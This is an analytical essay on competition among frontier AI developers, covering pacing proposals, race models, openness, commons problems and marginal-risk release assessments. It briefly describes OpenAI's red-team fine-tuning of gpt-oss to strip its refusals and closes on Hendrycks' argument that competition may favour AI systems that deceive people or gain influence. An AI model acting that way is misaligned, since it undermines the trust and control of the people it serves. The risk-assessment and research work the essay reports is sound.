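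Amodei also wants to slow outsiders. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, suggested that developers continue their research but withhold new capabilities from public use, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would give outsiders less to copy, but coalition members would also have more hidden models, so one of them could more easily break the agreement unnoticed.

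### The attempts of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They said society may need "the option to buy time" to address new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

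The statement argues that no company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but it does not call for a pause. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace the advance of AI, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. A week after the statement appeared, Gottheimer became one of the US congressmen to support it, in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The signatures showed that people at rival companies agreed on the problem, but did not commit any company to act.

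*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a more specific plan in September. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought earlier calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for developers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He now believed that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

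Anthropic committed only to the independent evaluators. These evaluators would make any later agreement easier to verify, and they could detect the kind of hidden progress that makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's September paper. An agreement among companies also faces a legal obstacle. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that, in Amodei's view, the US government would have to waive its antitrust rules before competitors could discuss limits. Those rules exist to prevent cartels, and a joint slowdown resembles one. For an agreement between states, Amodei pointed to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. SALT is an encouraging precedent for agreement between rivals, but less so for agreement among many parties, because it had only two.

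The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep the country out of global AI governance.

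The two governments nevertheless agreed to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in late September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to “super intelligence” dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei welcomed the channel in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It may help the governments respond to an accident and learn to trust each other, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

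By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the government and leading AI companies, had called for similar steps across the industry. His limits on pace were still proposals. He wanted a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic was testing a 14-day version on itself. In the repeated game, a compulsory wait reduces what a company can gain before its rivals and regulators respond.

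Amodei had also concluded that voluntary rules were not enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his argument that one company that refused to comply could endanger the public, so compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Meanwhile, the companies had not slowed down together. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic postponed training its next model.

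A law would replace an agreement among many companies with a decision by one government, which would avoid most of the problems in the repeated game but make the limits depend on that government. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would enforce the limits, and that large companies could write the rules to keep smaller ones out. A national law also would not bind developers abroad, so the size of the lead over them would still limit how much the law could slow domestic developers.

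### When agreements among many have worked

Agreements with many parties have sometimes succeeded. The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because governments had to control only a few manufacturers. Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it, and inspectors can concentrate on nuclear materials.

These cases suggest that the number of parties able to wreck an agreement matters more than the number who sign it. A firm too weak to take the market gains little by breaking one. If only 3 of 20 developers could reach the frontier, restraint in the repeated game would require a weight on future payoffs of 0.67 instead of 0.95. Alberto thought in September that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress at the frontier, although Google's later releases suggest that at least three companies mattered.

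Advanced chips come closest to being a supply that AI developers share and governments can police. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to these chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Few factories make the most advanced chips, so the tracking that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could start at those factories.

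But using chips to hold China back conflicts with using them to support an agreement that includes China. Export controls lengthen the American lead, which allows a longer slowdown. They also give China a reason to see pacing as a way of keeping it behind, and to build its own chip factories. If China succeeds in building them, the United States and its allies will no longer control the supply of chips that everyone needs.

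Wide distribution makes an agreement on development harder mainly because more developers can approach the frontier. Published weights and methods give newcomers a head start, and the existing developers need the consent of anyone who gets close enough to overtake them.

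## Whether wider access makes developers race harder

The fifth premise of the argument is that competition among developers leads to steps that harm them all. The first half of that premise is that developers that cannot agree on limits race, each deciding alone how much safety to give up to avoid falling behind. Wide distribution could make a race worse by bringing more developers close to the frontier. It could also ease a race, because a developer that expects to share in a rival's success loses less by coming second.

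### A race that the careless can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. The losing teams' precautions don't affect the chance of disaster, because those teams never finish their AIs.

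A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with carelessness. When µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. When µ is 10, it helps only a tenth as much.

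Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth se to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when se/µ equals 1/n, so

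s = µ/(en)

and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

More teams raise the danger because each is less likely to win. A team that will probably lose has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be, but a small cut in safety still improves its chances by as much as before. When µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 80 percent with five and 95 percent with twenty. A team without rivals has no reason to reduce safety, so adding a second team creates more than half of the danger, as it did in the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*.

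Armstrong and colleagues also solve their race model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know every team's capability. The table shows the results of their formulas at the highest level of enmity, e = 1.

| Importance of capability (µ) | Teams | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each knows its own | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
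| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it has little hope of winning otherwise, and a strong team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Wide distribution tends to increase this knowledge, since anyone can test a published model.

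This result does not necessarily count against the independent evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies, because the teams in this race cannot make agreements and learn only about each other's capability, not their precautions. The same information can help developers that have agreed on a common pace, even if it can harm those without an agreement.

### When more teams make the race safer

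In the last two rows of the table, five teams are safer than two if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. At full enmity this reversal is too small to matter much. It begins at a µ of about 7.3, where the chance of disaster is already down to 2.5 percent, and going from two teams to five never lowers that chance by more than 0.8 percentage points.

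The reversal is larger when teams mind losing less. At an enmity of 0.1 and a µ of 1.6, the chance of disaster is 16 percent with two teams and 9 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues write that when capability matters little, adding teams "will certainly worsen the situation", but under their formula this is not true at very low enmity. If enmity is below one-eleventh, five teams are safer than two at every value of µ, although the difference can be small. With enmity at 0.05 and µ at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 68 percent with two teams to 65 percent with five.

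In this model, the premise therefore holds when losing is nearly as bad as a disaster, unless capability matters so much that carelessness hardly helps a team win. It can fail when teams hardly mind a rival winning. Lower enmity reduces the danger in all three cases, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it through trust, joint projects and the sharing of technologies or discoveries. Their case for sharing is also an argument for openness.

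### How openness affects the lead and the prize

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) examines what would happen if developers promptly published their code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Developers would then differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them would come close to the frontier and the leader's advantage would shrink. Publishing weights reduces that advantage further.

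A developer can use a lead to improve safety in two ways, one of which is to pause. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to design and test, and that nobody can finish until the rest of the AI is working. A developer with a one-year lead can do this work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead may have to let a less careful developer finish first.

The other way is to accept a weaker system for a time. For example, a safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader far ahead could use the slow version while looking for a better method of control, but in a close race a developer using the unsafe version would win.

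Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Openness would therefore remove little of the time that any one of them could spend on safety before a rival caught up. But it threatens their shared lead over everyone else, which they would need to slow down together.

Openness can also weaken the motive for racing. If developers and their backers expect to share fully in the benefits of advanced AI even when someone else builds it first, they have less reason to put speed before safety and should find it easier to cooperate. In the race model's terms, openness lowers enmity by making the prize for winning smaller.

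Bostrom gives most weight to the loss of the leader's ability to slow down, and concludes that this could increase the risk of an existential catastrophe. He calls his analysis tentative. He also separates kinds of openness that people often discuss together:

- Sharing safety techniques seems to him clearly good, provided it does not reveal too much else.
- Being open about goals and governance can build trust between rivals.
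- Being open about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but may intensify the race.
- Publishing science and code is most worrying late in the race. Early on, much of that information would spread anyway before the final stage.

Openness also lets outside researchers study the most advanced systems. Bostrom suggests that developers can deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capability, because they get more objective feedback about capability. Outsiders may therefore contribute more to safety than to the speed of development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress and worries about advanced AI, has changed his mind in favour of openness.

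### Which effect is larger

The race model lets us compare the two effects. Openness raises the number of teams n, narrows the range of capabilities µ and lowers enmity e. If teams do not know their capabilities, the chance of disaster depends only on the ratio µ/(en). Openness therefore makes the race safer only if the factor by which it lowers enmity is larger than the factors by which it raises the number of teams and narrows the range of capabilities, multiplied together. The table uses invented numbers to show how far enmity would have to fall.

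| Situation | Teams (n) | Range of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed development | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Open, but the winner keeps the benefits | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 90% |
| Open, and enmity halves | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Open, and enmity falls by four-fifths | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Closed, but rivals share the benefits | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

In this example, openness has to cut enmity by four-fifths to offset the harm it does by making the race closer. The last row gives a better result because developers can share the benefits of a technology without publishing it. Bostrom mentions several ways to do this, including owning shares in each other's companies, joint research ventures and pledges to collaborate.

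A promise to share also has to be credible, because a losing team benefits only if the winner still shares at the end of the race, when the most valuable systems exist. Bostrom notes that a developer could start open and become closed later, and that a policy it can reverse is not a credible commitment to share.

Publishing a model's weights does not solve this problem, because the developer can still decline to publish the next model's. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 but now withholds those of its best models. An open release permanently gives up part of a lead, because the weights cannot be taken back, but it does not guarantee rivals access to later, more powerful systems. Bostrom suggests that a strong custom of openness could make future sharing more likely, but Meta's change of course shows how easily a company can abandon such a custom.

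A better argument is that openness makes winning the race less valuable. If everyone can download a nearly equal model within months, being first brings only a few months of extra profit, whatever anyone has promised. This should weaken ordinary commercial races. It has less effect when developers expect the first very powerful system to bring a permanent advantage, because the winner might secure that advantage before anyone could copy the system.

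### Whether racing benefits the racer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build it is not in a racer's own interest. This claim is stronger than saying that everyone would be better off if nobody raced, which the race model already implies.

When two teams don't know their capabilities, and µ and e are both 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each could expect 0.5. But a team that chose complete safety alone would win only one time in eight and expect 0.125. Racing therefore halves both teams' expected payoffs, but neither can do better by stopping alone.

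Teams have less reason to race if they mind losing less. If each team considers a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, neither benefits from racing and both choose complete safety. This effect is weaker when each team knows its own capability. Halving enmity, or how bad each team considers a rival's success, then lowers the chance of disaster only from 67 to 56 percent.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how bad it would be to lose. A government has more reason to race if it expects a rival's AI to bring permanent domination than if it expects a temporary disadvantage. Either expectation could be wrong, and a developer that overestimates how bad losing would be will take risks that are against its own interest. Persuading the developer that it has overestimated this might slow the race even without an agreement.

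### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the study. Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player's company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more in that round. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

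The company that went furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

When the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent, two players who were always safe could expect 59 units each, compared with about 7 each for two who were always unsafe. But in a nine-round race, a player who made just one unsafe choice against a rival who was always safe would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, for an average of 99 units.

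After the first round, 56 percent of choices were unsafe in both the group with a 60 percent maximum and the group with a 90 percent maximum. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted that people would choose safe development more often at 90 percent. In the group with a 10 percent maximum, which the researchers added later, 64 percent of choices were unsafe. Players' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

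The central findings come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers had not set out to test. The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. Allowing for some pairs being more careless throughout cut the estimated effect by more than half, compared with a similar analysis that did not allow for this. The smaller effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

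The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left the player's first choice out of the analysis. When the player had just chosen unsafely and the rival safely, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

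Every race in the experiment had exactly two players, so it does not test whether wider access makes a race worse. Nobody played without a rival, so it also cannot show how much of the carelessness came from competition. The setback hurt only the careless winner, while an AI disaster would harm many people who had no part in the decision. Company directors have far more at stake than a few pounds, and they have lawyers, regulators and staff to answer to. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that one developer's carelessness spreads to another that would not have cut corners first.

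### An experiment with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI language models play the same game and extended it to up to five players. In the first five rounds of two-player races, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people.

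The researchers ran 180 races with three to five players, using two small OpenAI models. Every player in a race was a copy of the same model. The two-player figures come from separate runs and show the range across the three levels of maximum risk.

| Model | Two players | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12 to 15% | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 50 to 58% | 84% | 87% | 84% |

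Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. Both models played least safely in groups of four, and GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost identically in groups of three and five. The largest difference was between GPT-5.4-nano's two-player and three-player races, but the two-player races were not set up for this comparison.

Even the comparison among three, four and five players does not isolate the effect of group size. The rewards in each round also changed, because the players split a fixed benefit. If everyone was careful, each player earned 1 unit per round with two players, earned a third of a unit with three, and lost a fifth of a unit with five. Larger groups also had longer instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. Pham and colleagues therefore do not claim to have measured the effect of adding a competitor.

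The models also may not have understood the game well. When the researchers tested another model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but it correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. Models that played the game were also very sensitive to instructions. When the researchers changed the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most daring, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

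These results therefore provide little evidence about how a sixth or tenth developer would affect competition between real companies. A language model told to act as a cautious executive has no investors, customers or staff to lose. The experiment neither confirms nor refutes the prediction that more teams make a race more dangerous.

### What the leading companies have done

The companies' conduct is better evidence, though harder to interpret because nobody can observe how they would have acted in 2026 with fewer competitors. Anthropic used to promise in its safety policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this promise and tied pausing to its lead over competitors. This fits Bostrom's argument that a developer needs a lead in order to slow down.

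The new policy also makes Anthropic's willingness to pause depend partly on how far capabilities have spread. If a competitor catches up, perhaps by building on published weights, Anthropic has less reason to pause, even though its own model is no safer than before. Any developer with a similar rule will be least willing to pause when the most rivals are close behind.

Yet in August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each unilaterally paused some of its training, so competition does not always force developers to continue. A developer has selfish reasons to avoid an accident, which could drive away customers, bring lawsuits or lead a government to intervene. The careless winner in the experiment with people likewise risked its own earnings. If the potential harm to itself is great enough, a company may stop for a while even with rivals close behind.

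The pauses are weaker evidence about a long or complete halt. Each covered only part of a company's training, so the company could continue other work and lose less ground. A company may also find it easier to pause while a main rival is dealing with similar problems. But Anthropic later postponed training its next model while Google released several new ones, which suggests a company will sometimes accept a disadvantage even when a competitor keeps going.

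The change in policy and the pauses are compatible if companies' willingness to hold back depends on how much they would lose by it. Companies can pause briefly when they see a serious problem, but they may lose their position if the pause lasts longer than their lead. Wider access shortens that lead, so it is more likely to prevent the long pauses that difficult safety work might need than the brief ones that follow an obvious failure.

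## How steps that each look beneficial can add up to harm

Competition can do harm even when no developer cuts corners to stay ahead. The fifth premise also covers steps that each benefit whoever takes them but together leave everyone worse off. Publishing an AI model or replacing a human manager with an AI system might be such a step.

### The tragedy of the commons

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. The herders therefore keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin concluded that shared resources need either private owners or rules that people agree to enforce on one another.

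AI releases could work the same way. Suppose a release earns its maker 10 and costs every developer 2, including the maker, perhaps because attacks that use the model lead to stricter rules for the whole industry. A release then leaves its maker 8 better off whatever the others do. If n developers each make one release, each ends with 10 − 2n. In the last column of the table, each release also gives every developer 3, for example through published methods that all of them can use.

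| Developers, all releasing | Result for each | Result for each with the shared benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +11 |
| 3 | +4 | +13 |
| 5 | 0 | +15 |
| 10 | −10 | +20 |

With ten developers, all would be better off if nobody released anything, yet each still gains by releasing. With three, everyone ends up better off. The shared benefit means each release now helps the other developers more than it harms them, which removes the tragedy. If the shared benefit were only 1, the tragedy would return with more than ten developers.

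The working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) gives five conditions for a tragedy of this kind: there are several independent actors, their choices harm others, each gains from the harmful choice whatever the rest do, all would be better off if everyone held back, and restraint is hard to enforce. Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five. In the release example, all would be better off holding back if there are ten developers but not if there are three, and once the shared benefit is counted, this condition fails for any number. The dispute about open releases is therefore largely about whether their effects on others are good or bad, and how large they are.

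Real releases have both good and bad effects. Moonshot's release of Kimi K2.5, for example, helped a developer on the other side of the world. Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its own model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

One harm that resembles overgrazing is the loss of reliable labels on AI-generated pictures, sound and text. A company that runs a closed model can mark everything the model produces, but people who run an open one can remove the marks. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that this makes fakes harder to recognise and large manipulation campaigns cheaper. One more model without reliable labels makes little difference, but if there are many, people can no longer assume that an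 unmarked picture is real.

The example leaves out people who are not developers. If a release benefits its maker by 8 and harms the public by 20, it does more harm than good even with a single developer. As with ordinary pollution, the harm falls on outsiders, so reducing the number of developers would not solve the problem. The example also assumes that every release does the same harm. If only the first release did harm, because later models added no new capabilities, ten developers would each end at plus 8.

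### How communities have avoided the tragedy

Hardin's herders never talk to each other. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who did, and reported in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for centuries without private owners or control by a distant government. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the mountain meadows in summer than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders could keep half of each fine. Hardin later accepted that he should have written about *unmanaged* commons.

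Ostrom also studied communities that failed, and identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements had in common. AI developers meet few of them fully.

| Condition | AI developers at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly met: few companies can build frontier models, but anyone can alter and republish open ones |
| Rules that suit local conditions | No common rules on releases |
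| Users help to make the rules | Partly met: leading companies take part in discussions, but most people affected do not |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Beginning: Anthropic works with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to admit them |
| Penalties that start small and grow | None that bind all developers |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | None: Anthropic made its complaints about distillation in public |
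| Governments let users organise themselves | Doubtful: antitrust law may stop American companies from agreeing on limits |
| In large commons, small groups work within larger ones | Beginning: the United States and China have announced a channel for reporting AI incidents |

The few companies at the frontier could meet several of these conditions, because they know one another and expect to keep dealing with one another. The conditions are much harder to meet among everyone who downloads and modifies a model. Dasdan is more pessimistic and calculates that governing transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than controlling nuclear weapons. This comparison deserves little weight because it depends on how one scores very different problems.

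Overgrazing is also easier to correct than an open release. Herders who send up too many cows one summer can send fewer the next, and a small fine is a sensible first penalty because the first offence does little damage. Since nobody can withdraw a published model, developers who wanted to copy Törbel's approach would have to check models before release.

### How judging releases by marginal risk can raise the accepted risk

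Many developers judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what is already available. If nine open models can already help with some crime, a tenth model with the same ability may add very little risk. A developer using this test seems to avoid Hardin's problem, because it holds back whenever its own release would make things worse.

Suppose a rule lets a developer publish a model up to 10 percent riskier than the best open model before it. Each new model then becomes the baseline for the next, so after twelve releases that each use the full allowance, the accepted risk is about 3.1 times its original level (1.1^12).

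| Increase allowed per release | After 6 releases | After 12 releases | After 24 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 3.1 times | 9.8 times |
| 20% | 3.0 times | 8.9 times | 79 times |

Everyone in this example follows the rule. A single company could produce the same result by comparing each new model only with its last one. But with more developers there are more releases each year, and the least cautious developer raises the baseline against which the others compare their models.

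Risk can also build up without a rule that explicitly allows small increases. Tests of dangerous abilities are imprecise, so a developer that finds no significant increase in risk may have missed a small one. If errors that favour release mostly go undetected, the baseline level of risk gradually rises while everyone believes it is unchanged.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some form to comparison with competitors. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, for instance, let the companies relax their safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI added that it would keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Williams and colleagues warn that standards could erode slowly through small increases in risk,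 or suddenly if one careless company gives all the others a reason to relax theirs.

They also think a second model of equal ability may add risk. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users. A criminal may also get more help from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

The marginal risk from each developer also looks smallest when total risk is highest. If three developers each had an independent 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance would be 99.2 percent, and removing one of them would lower it only to 96 percent. Each could truthfully claim to add just 3.2 percentage points. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, the risk from each should be at least a third to a tenth of the total, but this fails when the risks are large. Judging developers by marginal risk is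 therefore more dangerous than the post suggests, because it gives them the most freedom when the others are already behaving recklessly.

### The assessments of gpt-oss and Inkling

OpenAI judged its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by both a fixed threshold and a comparison. Under its safety framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model did not reach the "High" level for biology or hacking, even after OpenAI fine-tuned it for harm.

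*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes that fine-tuning, in which OpenAI researchers imitated a skilled attacker with more than a million dollars' worth of computing time. They trained the model until it refused almost nothing, then trained it further on biology with a web browser and on hacking challenges. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the resulting model scored one point higher on one test, and lower on the others, than the company's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already placed below the High level. None of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

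OpenAI first compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, another open model. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher on average. Before OpenAI had finished, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

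The baseline therefore rose during the assessment, which made the same model look less exceptional. A ratchet would work this way, but this case doesn't show that one operated, because the fixed threshold had not moved and OpenAI might have published the model anyway. OpenAI also had not fine-tuned the rival models for harm, so it probably underestimated their capabilities and made gpt-oss look more exceptional by comparison. Still, gpt-oss did significantly better than all three rivals on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting.

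Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that developers should consider absolute risk too, since a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels even if no single release increases risk much. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's comparison "a moving target" and object that it had no external oversight. The objection about oversight is partly unfair, because three outside reviewers examined the method and OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, although the reviewers had no power to stop the release.

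Thinking Machines relied more heavily on comparison when it published Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, on 15 July 2026. Because Inkling was not among the most capable models, the company mainly considered whether it would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, according to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations and made fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests. These versions remained comparable to existing open models in hacking and in biological, chemical and nuclear subjects.

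Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) supports the claim that Inkling did not lead the field. On a test of command-line tasks, for example, Inkling scored 63.8 percent, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 percent. The test measures general ability rather than danger, but Inkling's lower score makes a large hidden advance in hacking less likely. Inkling therefore probably did little to raise the baseline.

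Thinking Machines' published conclusion about Inkling's risk is relative to other open models, and it gives no fixed level of danger at which it would refuse to publish. It accepts that staying below the dangerous frontier is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. It says it plans to set out its stopping conditions later. Until it does, its published method doesn't prevent the risk it accepts from rising as the models it uses for comparison become more dangerous.

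That baseline rose sharply almost at once, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete AISI's simulated network attack. A developer with a similar model would have found it much better at hacking than other open models before K3's release, but level with the best of them afterwards.

### The case for marginal risk, and a fixed baseline

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known case for judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what already exists, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They objected to studies that showed only that an open model could help someone cause harm. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little danger if an internet search gives the same explanation. They asked researchers to identify the threat, establish the existing risk and defences,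 show how much risk open models add, and consider how easily people could defend against the added risk. For most kinds of misuse they reviewed, including biological attacks and hacking, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

There is good reason to compare a new model's risk with the risk that already exists. Without that baseline, a government could ban a useful model and leave attackers as capable as before. Absolute risk is also harder to estimate, because catastrophes are rare. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise calls for careful analysis of marginal risk and notes that most research on open models doesn't provide it.

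But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues wanted to know how much risk open models added to a world without them, not how each open model compared with the previous one. The ratchet appears only when a developer replaces that baseline with the latest release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are often unclear about which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline might be the technology available in 2023, while a "post-AI" one includes the most dangerous models now in circulation.

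Measuring risk against a fixed baseline would stop small increases from adding up without limit. If the limit is 30 percent above the risk at some agreed date, two successive increases of 10 percent are acceptable because they compound to 21 percent, but a third would bring the total to 33 percent and break the limit. Developers could still compare a release with the latest open models to judge how much risk it adds, as long as the total stays below the limit.

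The framework by Tse and colleagues, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.ai, combines marginal risk with "red lines", outcomes that developers must not allow, and "yellow lines", which give early warning. For open-weight models, it calls for warnings at lower levels of capability because the developer cannot add protection later. Z.ai's involvement is significant because it is a leading open-weight developer, but the framework does not by itself show how the company will act when a valuable model crosses a line.

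A fixed limit has its own drawbacks. It can become too strict as defences improve, so someone has to revise it, and developers will push for changes that favour them. Once one developer has exceeded the limit, holding back similar models from other developers may prevent little harm. The limit is most useful before anyone exceeds it, so its success depends as much on agreement among developers as on measurement.

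### Selection for AI systems that compete well

Some writers fear a slower version of the tragedy, in which competition favours whoever gives up something that people value. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, made an evolutionary argument of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, traits that persist across generations, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions as companies and armed forces try out many systems, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Systems that deceive people or gain influence may spread because these traits help them compete.

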